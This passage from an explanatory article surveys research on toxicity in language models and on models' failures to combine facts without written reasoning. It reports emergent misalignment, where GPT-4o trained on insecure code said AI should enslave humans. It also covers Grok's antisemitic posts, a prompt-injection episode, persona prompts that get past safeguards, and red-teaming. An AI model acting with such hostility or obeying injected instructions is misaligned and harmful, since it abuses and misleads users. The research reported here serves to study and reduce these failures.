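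The rest came from small changes across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons shifted away from toxicity and the others shifted toward it, so toxicity fell overall. Copying the changes in all the neurons that shifted away from toxicity reproduced most of DPO's effect in Llama 3.1 8B and exceeded it in Mistral 7B. A developer therefore can't expect to remove toxicity by deleting a few neurons.

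The model's remaining ability to produce toxic text makes detoxification easier to undo. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tested this by training detoxified models on just ten toxic examples. They compared models detoxified with DPO and with their own method, REPO. In REPO, a small classifier is trained to distinguish toxic tokens from harmless ones by their internal representations, while the model learns to make the two indistinguishable. A second part of the objective keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to those of the original model. The table shows average toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts.

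| Small open model | Untreated | After DPO | DPO, then ten toxic examples | After REPO | REPO, then ten toxic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

Ten examples brought back almost half of the toxicity that DPO had removed from GPT-2 Medium. Some toxicity also returned after REPO, though less, so even a method designed to erase toxic representations did not erase them completely.

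These findings may not apply to every form of preference training. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods, including DPO, in three families of open models and found that the methods changed the models' internal representations in different ways. A toxic ability that training bypassed but did not remove is one possible reason a normally polite chatbot might produce a message like the one Gemini sent to Vidhay Reddy, but no published evidence links that message to this mechanism.

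### Detoxification as evidence of cause

If changing a component makes a model less toxic, that component must influence toxic output. Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to attention heads in four small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their method, CausalDetox, estimates how far each head's output is necessary and sufficient for toxicity. A head scores highly if removing its signal would make toxic text harmless and adding it would make harmless text toxic. The researchers then steered the highest-scoring heads away from toxicity.

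For Llama 3 8B, steering 36 heads lowered the average toxicity score on prompts from ToxiGen from 0.25 to 0.18. When the heads were chosen by how accurately a probe could read toxicity from them, the score fell only to 0.21. A head can therefore contain information about toxicity without having much influence on how toxic the output is. Human raters also found a drop in toxicity, from 0.240 to 0.184, but they rated only 60 outputs per method, so the difference amounts to three or four outputs.

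In another test, steering more heads more strongly brought the score close to zero but made the text much less coherent. The estimates of necessity and sufficiency depend on assumptions about what else affects the heads, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have fully identified the causes. Together with the work on neurons, their results suggest that toxic output depends on many parts of the network rather than one "toxicity module".

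Another method leaves the model unchanged and corrects its probabilities as it writes. Surana and colleagues replicated an earlier test of this method, called DExperts, on GPT-2 Small. It uses two further copies of the model, an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones:

new probability ∝ base probability × (expert probability / anti-expert probability)^1.5

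Suppose the base model gives an insult a probability of 10%, the expert 5% and the anti-expert 20%. The ratio of expert to anti-expert is 0.25, which becomes 0.125 when raised to the power of 1.5, so the insult's weight falls from 10% to 1.25% before rescaling.

In the replication, the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.2% to zero on RealToxicityPrompts and was 1.5% on ToxiGen prompts. Surana and colleagues conclude that the method works less well on implicit hate. This is plausible because the anti-expert learned mostly from explicit abuse. However, they did not measure the untreated model on ToxiGen, and they allowed longer continuations there. They also scored the results with Perspective, which often misses implicit hate.

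The method made generation about ten times slower. The result shows that contrasting two sets of comments is enough to steer a model away from open abuse. It does not show where the toxicity is inside the base model or test Lee and colleagues' finding about DPO.

### When narrow training changes a model's character

Training data without insults or threats can also make a model hostile. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 such examples, in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws without telling the user. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions. In some answers it said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

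The apparent intention behind the code mattered. The same code did not produce the broad change when the user in the training examples requested it for a computer security class. This suggests that the model had learned something about what kind of assistant would secretly supply insecure code, not just how to write it.

Other kinds of flawed data also cause the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues produced it in small open models, including one with half a billion parameters, by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Not all of the resulting answers are toxic, since a polite suggestion to take too many pills is harmful but not abusive.

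OpenAI looked for the internal cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Its researchers trained versions of GPT-4o on incorrect advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, then used a sparse autoencoder to see which features had become more active. The most important was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary training text was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

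Steering the original model toward this feature produced harmful answers, and steering a badly behaved model away from it reduced them. These results suggest how narrow training can have broad effects. Pretraining text includes many villains, and the model learns to predict how they speak. Training on bad advice may then strengthen a character the model already represents, along with the hostility that usually goes with it. Training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

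### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and other Anthropic researchers developed a way to measure such changes of character. They studied three main traits, which they called evil, sycophancy and hallucination, in two small open models (Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). For each trait, another language model wrote pairs of opposing system prompts and a set of questions. For evil, one prompt might tell the model being studied to be malicious, and the other to be helpful and kind.

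The small model answered the questions under both prompts, and a third model checked which answers showed the trait. The researchers then averaged the internal state over the tokens of each group of answers and subtracted:

v = average state when the trait is present − average state when it is absent

The result is the persona vector for that trait at one layer. To steer the model, the researchers added a multiple of the vector to the internal state as the model wrote each token:

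new state = old state + α × v

With a positive α, the evil vector made the model propose unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent facts. A negative α reduced the trait, but strong negative steering also lowered the model's general ability. Adding the vector during training and removing it afterwards worked better, because the training data then pushed the parameters less toward the trait.

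The same study provides direct evidence on whether toxicity and hallucination share a cause. Chen and colleagues trained the models on datasets that each contained one kind of fault. Data designed to bring out one trait sometimes raised others, and training on flawed mathematics made a model more malicious. Betley and colleagues found a similar link in the other direction. Their models trained on insecure code also gave more false answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

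The traits partly overlapped. The further training moved a model along a trait's vector, the more the model then showed that trait, with strong correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. Movement along the vector also correlated with the other traits, less strongly but still substantially, at 0.34 to 0.86. A general shift toward a "bad assistant" could explain the overlap, and the difference suggests that each trait also has its own causes.

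Such a shift can explain why a model trained on bad advice also invents facts, but most hallucinations can arise without it. Kalai and colleagues' proof that pretraining leads to errors would apply equally to training text with no abuse in it.

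## Which prompts draw out toxic output?

People sometimes provoke toxic output by accident, for example by asking a model to continue an angry post. This matters more to ordinary users than deliberate provocation does. Some people also provoke toxic output on purpose, to test a model or embarrass its developer, and their attempts show what the model can still produce after post-training.

### Unfinished sentences

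In the oldest kind of test, a model continues a text from its opening. In 2020, half of the non-toxic prompts in the RealToxicityPrompts collection produced at least one toxic continuation from GPT-3 in 25 attempts. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) ran the collection's first 1,000 prompts 100 times each on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. Most prompts never led to toxic text, and only 0.6% of OLMo's continuations were toxic.

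The paper describes both models as tuned to avoid toxicity, but it links to the base versions. If the researchers used those, preference training cannot explain the low rate, which might instead come from cleaner training data or a classifier that flags less text as toxic.

The remaining risk was concentrated in a few prompts. If every prompt had carried the same 0.6% risk, about 55% of them would have produced no toxic text in 100 attempts, and hardly any would have produced it five times or more. But an unfinished sentence about Hillary Clinton led to toxic text 19 times on each model, and another mentioning Donald Trump did so 27 times on Llama but only 3 times on OLMo. Both sentences break off in the middle of describing someone, and neither contains an insult.

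To find out which words mattered, Goethals and colleagues took the prompts that most often led to toxic text, hid one word at a time and drew 100 new continuations. They counted a word as a cause if hiding it brought the number of toxic continuations below five. In most prompts, hiding any one of four or five words was enough. Llama continued one sentence, about the news site Breitbart and the Confederate flag, with toxic text nine times. Hiding "Bannon" reduced this to zero, but so did hiding "Under". The toxic continuations seem to depend on the whole sentence, so a filter that looks for particular words would miss such prompts.

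Some of these "causes" may be due to chance. OLMo produced six toxic continuations of the Breitbart sentence. If its true rate was 6%, the unchanged sentence would produce fewer than five in about 28% of reruns. The sentence has 17 words, so four or five of them would pass the test even if hiding them made no difference. Hiding the words the researchers list for OLMo cut the count to zero or one, which is stronger evidence. However, the researchers had selected prompts with high counts, so the true rate may have been lower than 6%.

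### Prompts that already contain abuse

Abusive prompts make abusive replies much more likely. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, measured this in seven older open models. They used prompts from DecodingTrust, a 2023 collection of tests, and scored the replies with Perspective. The table shows what they call toxicity probability.

| Open model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
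|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 99.5% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 79.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.8% | 2.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 98.4% | 20.9% |
| Bloom 7B | 95.6% | 10.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 87.0% | 5.9% |

In these models, post-training reduced toxic output much more on non-toxic prompts than on toxic ones. The "Instruct" versions, which have had post-training, had toxicity figures 78% to 87% lower than the base versions on non-toxic prompts, but only 20% to 36% lower on toxic prompts.

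The exact meaning of the percentages is unclear. Zhang and colleagues define toxicity probability as the average toxicity score, but the percentages can't be averages, because several are higher than the expected maximum toxicity for the same model and prompts. The percentages may instead be the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, which is the usual definition. The paper does not give the number of continuations per prompt, so its figures are not comparable with those from other studies.

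The study also looked for vocabulary and sentence structures associated with toxic output. The researchers took prompts whose continuations scored at least 0.8 and estimated how much each token contributed. Nouns made up 25% of the most influential tokens in the prompts, more than any other part of speech, and often named minority groups. About a third of the influential tokens were the main word of a clause, usually a verb. The researchers conclude from this that short, direct sentences encourage toxic replies.

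The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Nouns are common in all English text, and every clause has a main word, which makes up a larger share of a short clause than of a long one. Zhang and colleagues did not compare these shares with those in prompts that led to harmless replies. Unlike Goethals and colleagues, they also did not change the prompts to see whether the replies changed.

### Hostile conversations

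About a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot, according to a report covered in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026). *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models from mid-2026 respond to such users. Each model went through 48 conversations, half in English and half in Chinese. Each conversation began with a harmless task, such as fixing code or planning, and the user became steadily more abusive over five turns.

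By the fifth turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro had declared the conversation over in 24 of its 48 conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol in 15, Qwen3 Max in 13 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 10. The other four models never did. Grok 4.5 was still doing some work on the task in 44 conversations and GPT-5.5 in 38. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 always offered further help, but their fifth replies included work on the task in only 8 and 7 conversations, respectively. Guey and colleagues did not score the replies for toxicity, so the study does not show whether any model returned the abuse.

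A model is more likely to become hostile if its task is to take part in an argument. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) gave ChatGPT 4.0 five real disputes over parking spaces, one turn at a time. They asked it for the most plausible response, according to *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026). As the disputes became more heated, so did ChatGPT's responses, which eventually included insults, profanity and threats.

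Tantucci and Culpeper argue that developers train ChatGPT both to avoid rudeness and to imitate human conversation, in which people tend to answer rudeness with rudeness. The researchers also asked for a plausible reply in a shouting match, which is a rude one, so ChatGPT was partly following instructions. A novelist who asked for realistic dialogue might welcome a similar result. The finding doesn't show that ChatGPT would insult a rude user who asked for help with code.

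### Implied insults

ChatGPT often avoided open insults in the parking disputes and was rude by implication instead. *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* gives the example "thank you … for ruining my day", in which polite words clash with their context. People rely on implied rudeness much less. In an earlier study of face-to-face disputes involving religious hate crime, 89.3% of the impolite utterances used openly impolite language. The difference may arise because post-training discourages offensive words more effectively than hostility.

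Implied rudeness is not necessarily milder than open rudeness. A small 2011 study by Culpeper suggested that people judge unconventional insults as more impolite than conventional ones, other things being equal. Toxicity classifiers often miss implied insults, so a model that moves from open insults to implied ones may appear to have improved.

Asking a model to generalise about a group of people can also produce implicit toxicity, because the most likely answer may be a polite stereotype. In RTP-LX, a multilingual successor to RealToxicityPrompts, native speakers label microaggressions (subtle slights against a group) as well as insults and attacks on identity.

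### Languages other than English

PolygloToxicityPrompts (Jain et al., 2024) contains 425,000 prompts from real text in 17 languages. Models tended to be more toxic in languages with less available training text, according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026). The survey *The Scales of Justitia* (2025) reports that toxicity rose with model size within the same family. Models with instruction and preference training were less toxic than base models, but the choice of preference method made little difference.

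A likely reason for the gap between languages is that developers have fewer examples of good behaviour in less common languages. Perspective, the classifier that supplied the scores, also varied in accuracy between languages, which may explain part of the gap.

An insult may lose its force or gain a new meaning in translation, so people adapted the RTP-LX prompts to each of 28 languages instead of translating them literally.

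The weakness in less common languages may be fairly easy to reduce. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) tested a small open Llama model with 8 billion parameters. RTP-LX prompts in these languages often got past its safeguards before the researchers trained it to refuse harmful requests. Afterward, prompts in both multilingual tests succeeded about 1% to 4% of the time on average, whichever languages they used for training. English-only training worked best on RTP-LX, with success rates of 1.56% for widely used languages and 0.99% for less common ones. Refusal training in one language can therefore carry over to others, at least in this model.

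A model can also produce abusive words that are not in the prompt. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), pairs of models held 3,110 conversations in Bangla, each 16 turns long and based on a derogatory term. The models introduced 57 new slurs in total, across about 21 conversations (0.68%). Almost all the conversations ended calmly, and only 0.48% remained unresolved. The model cast as the aggressor made peace first in 87% of conversations, compared with 13% for the one cast as the victim.

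### Grok in July 2025

A company can accidentally provoke toxic output from a chatbot it runs, and the effect can be widespread because the company's instructions apply to every conversation. This happened in July 2025 with Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI operates on the social network X.

In Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI explains that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July it updated software that runs before the language model. The update unexpectedly brought back old instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, an outdated instruction led Grok to match the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones.

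On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). That day, xAI said it was removing the posts and had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports. The old instructions had been active for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. The company later apologised, removed the old code and published Grok's new system prompt.

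In its apology, xAI said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This is only partly convincing, because although the instructions came from outside the model, an instruction can only make some replies more likely than others, and the model must already be able to write those replies. xAI's explanation fits the tests with abusive prompts, in which models tended to copy the tone of their input. Grok's input included posts from X, so an instruction to match their tone would have had a similar effect.

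### Assigned personas

A persona is a character that a user or operator tells the model to play. Most personas are harmless, such as a tutor or a game character, but a hateful one can be used to provoke abuse on purpose, because the model predicts what that character would say. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that among prompts designed to get past safeguards, those that change the assistant's character activate GPT-4o's "toxic persona" feature most strongly.

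In 2023, Deshpande and colleagues reported that a persona could make ChatGPT up to six times as toxic as it was by default. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, adapted this test for four Chinese models. They assigned each model a persona and asked it to say something about one of 240 social groups, such as rural people or younger sisters. Some requests were neutral, while others asked for something good, bad or toxic. The researchers discarded refusals, took the highest Perspective score among the remaining replies, and calculated

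r = score with the persona / score without a persona

An r of 1 means that the persona made no difference. Qwen-Turbo had a median r of about 9.4 when given a "hateful" persona and asked for something toxic. DeepSeek-V3 exceeded 10 with a "nasty" persona, even for some milder requests. Hunyuan-Standard typically had an r of only 1 to 1.3. Ernie 4.5 Turbo had the highest value, above 40, when given a "dreadful" persona and asked for something good.

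These ratios can make the effect look larger than it is. Ernie's default scores were close to zero, and a rise from 0.01 to 0.4 is a factor of 40. A default score of 0.04 multiplied by 9.4 is about 0.38, still below the usual cut-off of 0.5 for toxic text. But some individual results were clearly toxic. When DeepSeek-V3 played a "nasty person", its score reached 0.92 for text about younger sisters and 0.86 for text about middle school students.

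The models refused most often when the request concerned sexual orientation, disease, disability, race, ethnicity or religion, and seldom when it concerned age, education or social status. Developers may have concentrated their safeguards on the best-known targets of hate speech.

### Other deliberate provocation

In August 2026, users provoked Grok into making false accusations against Musk and calling for his assassination. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site that cites the magazine Futurism, the users got the chatbot to repeat claims from their own X profiles. Grok also repeated hostile material from its input in 2025, but the provocation then did not come from users.

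IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports Grok's explanation that prompt injection caused its false accusation. Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model processes, such as a web page or a profile. The explanation is plausible, but a chatbot's account of its own failure is weak evidence of the cause because it is also generated text.

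Disguised requests can raise toxicity sharply because they often get past a model's safeguards. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) found a similarly steep rise in harmful replies more generally.

Before release, developers search for prompts that draw out toxic output, a practice known as red-teaming. They can automate part of this work by having one program write prompts and another score the replies. Automation helps because a fixed set of prompts covers only a small part of what people might type.

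Goethals and colleagues demonstrated this on a small scale with OLMo 2 1B by having another model write new prompts using words from their earlier results. OLMo's replies were toxic 2.3% of the time when the words came from the worst prompts, and 3.0% when they came from the list of likely causes. Both rates are well above the 0.6% for the original RealToxicityPrompts collection, so a model can do well on that collection and still have weaknesses it does not reveal. The difference between 2.3% and 3.0% could easily be due to chance, because the researchers drew only 100 samples for each.

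### How much the results depend on the test

Toxicity rates can differ greatly even for the same model. Llama 3.1 8B had a toxicity probability of about 20% on the non-toxic DecodingTrust prompts, yet for most of the RealToxicityPrompts sentences it produced no toxic text in 100 attempts. The two studies used different prompts, classifiers and measures, so the results do not contradict each other. Both studies used small open models, and their rates do not apply to current commercial chatbots. Goethals and colleagues give no toxicity rate for commercial systems, but note that most have safeguards against toxicity and seldom produce it.

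Detecting rarer toxic output takes more samples. The Trump prompt led OLMo to toxic text in 3 of 100 attempts. If 3% is its true rate, a test would find nothing toxic 47% of the time with 25 attempts and 5% of the time with 100. A prompt with no toxic continuation in 100 attempts could still have a true rate of up to about 3%.

Refusal rates also depend on the number of attempts. When Liu and colleagues repeated identical requests ten times, the refusal rate fell from about 30% to below 20% for Qwen-Turbo and from nearly 50% to just above 30% for Hunyuan-Standard. They suggest that the safeguards are unstable. But each attempt was a separate conversation, so earlier attempts could not have affected later ones. The drop more likely comes from the study's strict rule, which counts a request as refused only if the model declines every time, so more attempts mean fewer refusals.

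The choice of classifier matters most for text that is rude without being abusive. In August 2026, ChatGPT users noticed it swearing more, even in a recipe, according to Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*. The change roughly coincided with a new default model for free users, and OpenAI declined to comment. Viltovsky's *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом* ("ChatGPT has started swearing") reports that OpenAI's guidelines discourage profanity by default but allow it in some contexts, such as when a user asks the model to talk like a pirate.

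The benchmarking firm Vals also found that newer models swear more than older ones, especially when they struggle with a hard task, according to *Newer AI Models Swear Like Sailors, Study Finds* (2026). Detoxify, which counts all profanity as toxic, would record this as a rise in toxicity, though a human rater looking for threats, hatred or demeaning language might find no change.

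## Why do models fail to combine facts when they answer at once?

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has every fact it needs. This often happens when the model has to combine several facts and answer at once, without a chain of thought.

"Where was the director of *Titanic* born?" is a two-hop question because answering it takes two facts. James Cameron directed *Titanic* (the bridging fact), and he was born in Kapuskasing, Ontario. Asking for the province of the director's birthplace would add a third hop. The original question doesn't name Cameron, so the model has to identify him to find the birthplace. A model that writes out its reasoning can write "James Cameron" and then continue as if the question had been about him. A model that answers at once has to start with "Kapuskasing", so it must both identify Cameron and use that result inside the network.

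### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap. They measured how often a model that had answered each single-fact question correctly still failed the question that combined those facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) recounts that the gap was significant in several models of the time.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested two small open models on questions with up to four hops. The table, derived from their counts, shows how often the models answered the single-fact questions correctly but failed the question that joined them. For example, Llama 3 8B answered both single-fact questions correctly for 1,029 two-hop questions, but failed 420 of those two-hop questions.

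| Small open model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 59% | 59% |

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model joined the facts. Biographies of Cameron mention both *Titanic* and Kapuskasing, so a model may have learned to connect the two directly. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could also guess "the United States" just because her name often appears near it. According to Balesni and colleagues, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has some internal pathways that join two facts and others that take such shortcuts.

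*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025) reduced this problem by leaving out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. The best models then combined the facts 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. A single figure for the compositionality gap can therefore hide large differences between types of question.

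### Recalling the bridging fact too late

The best-known explanation is that a transformer's layers run in a fixed order. To answer the *Titanic* question at once, the network has to identify Cameron in one layer and look up his birthplace in a later one. If it identifies him in layer 20 but stores his birthplace in layer 10, it can't look up the town because the computation has already passed layer 10.

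In 2024, Biran and colleagues found evidence that models can run out of layers before they combine the facts. In many cases the model had identified the bridging person or thing, but its later layers did not use it. They then tried back-patching, which copies the internal state from a later layer into an earlier one and runs the model from there, so that the earlier layers start with "James Cameron" already in the state. This improved the models' answers to multi-hop questions.

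### Facts learned in separate documents

Balesni and colleagues tested whether models can combine facts that they have never seen together. To rule out shortcuts, they invented the facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 693 such pairs. They wrote each fact in 30 ways and put the two facts in a pair in separate training examples. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included a question that required both facts, along with its answer, so that the models could learn the task. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

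The four models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them in writing, but none did better than chance when they had to answer at once.

Late recall alone cannot explain a failure this complete. If the network stored each fact in a random layer, the two facts would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should be at least 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the facts into the right order in Llama 3 8B. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on facts about who is married to whom, and only layers 12 to 24 on facts about who was born where. Accuracy on the joined questions did not improve. They then added a training objective that pushed the network to represent the spouse's name by layer 10. The network learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

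Llama 3 8B did answer some questions that required combining two facts when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. It also had some success when only one of the facts was invented. For example, the researchers taught it that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked for the release year of her favourite language. Across many such questions, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, but answered only about 20% of the combined questions correctly. If it had combined the facts every time it knew both, it would have answered about 64% correctly, roughly three times as many.

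Balesni and colleagues suspect that the failure comes from how the network represents the bridge. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce the name Hay, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to respond to that name in the input. The internal state that leads to the output "Hay" may not trigger the second lookup. Writing the name down solves this because the name then becomes part of the input. This explanation doesn't account for why the facts are easier to combine when the second one is real, and the researchers leave that question open.

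A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records could run into the same problem. The model may recall each record correctly and still fail a question that connects two of them.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

Liu and colleagues dispute the idea that models generally work through the hops in order. They used Patchscopes, a method that takes the internal state at one position and layer and inserts it into a different prompt, designed to make the model describe what the state represents. If the description mentions Cameron, the original state contained information about him.

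On two-hop questions, the results fitted the step-by-step account. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge became readable at the position of the question's subject, at layer 4.6 on average. The answer became readable at the end of the question, at layer 10.1. But on four-hop questions, the answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge at layer 5.6. A network that computed each step from the previous one could not produce this order, which the researchers call layer-order inversion.

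The averages for GPT-J-6B are less clear. On four-hop questions, its answer appeared at layer 9.5 on average, later than any of the three bridges appeared at the subject's position. Descriptions generated from early layers are also noisy, although Liu and colleagues filtered them as a check. An answer readable in an early layer might sometimes be only a guess based on the question's wording, since a question that asks for a country makes certain countries likely from the start.

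Liu and colleagues propose a "recall-and-extract" account, in which such guesses play a role. The early layers recall many related facts at once, some more strongly than others, at several positions in the text. Attention in the later layers then picks out the answer. Working through the hops in order is the most likely route, but the model can also recall the final answer directly. To test this, they disturbed the internal state at different positions and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J-6B, the weaker model, disturbing the early layers had more effect at the end of the question than at its subject. In Llama 3 8B, it had much less effect at the end of the question, so the stronger model seems to depend less on direct guesses.

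The compositionality gaps also fit this account. Llama 3 8B succeeded on 59% of the two-hop questions for which it had both facts. If each extra hop added the same independent risk of failure, it would succeed on 35% of three-hop questions and 21% of four-hop ones. Its actual success rate was 41% for both. This is only a rough check because the questions differ between the groups, but it suggests that the model often reaches the answer without completing every hop.

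The researchers then found two weaknesses in cases where the model answered every single-fact question correctly but failed the joined one. The early layers often recalled the later facts too weakly, even though the model could recall them when asked directly. In other cases the answer was present, but the later layers did not make it stronger than the bridges. In the *Titanic* example, the words "director of *Titanic*" might fail to bring up Kapuskasing, or Kapuskasing might come up but be no stronger than "James Cameron".

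The two accounts are partly compatible, because late recall may well explain many failures on two-hop questions, where Liu and colleagues found no inversion. Their evidence comes from only two small open models, and they did not test whether strengthening early recall would correct the errors.

### How many hops current models manage

Commercial models have become much better at answering multi-hop questions without written steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026), Greenblatt tested them on real facts that seldom appear together. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Greenblatt chose the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time.

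GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly. The table shows results for two newer models, with and without "filler" (the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question).

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

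On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. These percentages cover all the questions, so some failures may come from missing facts rather than from failing to combine them. The Gemini figures are also slightly uncertain because users cannot turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning may have gone unreported.

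Counting to 300 as filler gives the network more positions at which to compute, but it adds no facts, intermediate results or layers. If a shortage of layers were the only obstacle, filler should help very little. The large gains suggest that weak recall is also a problem, as Liu and colleagues found in small open models.

Steps that must happen in sequence are much harder for models than steps that can happen in parallel. Greenblatt asked models to add two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Leonhard Euler died. The network can look up both numbers at the same time. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% of these questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When the models also had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, accuracy fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. The extra lookup is easy on its own, but it cannot begin until the sum is ready.

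By September 2026, the limit had moved again. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, tested two OpenAI models on 24 new questions. One asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Each harder version replaces one more name with a description. Belgrade becomes a capital on the Danube, the Danube becomes a river that flows through Ulm, and Ulm becomes Albert Einstein's birthplace.

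| Question starts from | Steps needed | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts GPT-6 Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when at least one of the facts is fairly rare, and GPT-5.6 Sol's at two to three. OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 replies from each model. The test was informal, with few questions and only 20 to 50 attempts at each, so the difference between 62% and 70% could be due to chance, but the gap between the two models is far too large to be. The results predate GPT-6.2 Astra, which may manage more hops.

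### Why GPT-6 Astra improved

One possible reason is looping, in which a model runs some of its layers more than once before producing a token. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), the technology publication The Information first reported that Astra uses this design. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited how much the model relies on looping.

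Looping would directly address late recall. If the network identifies Cameron near the end of one pass, the next pass can take that result back to the layers that store the birthplace, much as back-patching does. Subramani considers this a likely explanation, even if the loops at most double the model's effective depth. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, which Subramani finds unsatisfying because it doesn't identify a mechanism. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that looping adds hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, so a larger model could have the same effect. Comparing Astra with Sol can't show which explanation is right, because the two models may differ in many other ways.

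### When the facts are in the prompt

Greenblatt spared Claude Opus 4.5 from having to recall facts from training by putting a table of possible answers for each hop in the prompt, such as a list of Nobel Prize winners by year. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered all two- and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop ones, without writing out any steps. Much of its difficulty with ordinary multi-hop questions must therefore come from recalling the facts.

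These tables were tidy, and exact text matching was enough to use them. Real documents are harder because the model has to find the relevant passages among similar ones. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) studied this in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, using small open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and repeating some tests on one with 32 billion. Each prompt contained 18 documents, and the answer required two of them. The researchers divided the documents into the first, middle and last six, and placed the two required ones either in the same group or in different groups.

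The position of the two documents affected accuracy more than the distance between them, which usually made a difference of no more than three percentage points within a group. On MuSiQue, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, Ministral 8B was right 29.7% of the time when both documents were in the first group and 18.7% when both were in the middle group. With one document in each, it was right 21.5% of the time, below the average of the two figures (24.2%). Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest link effect, in which accuracy falls toward the level of the least visible evidence because the model needs both documents to answer.

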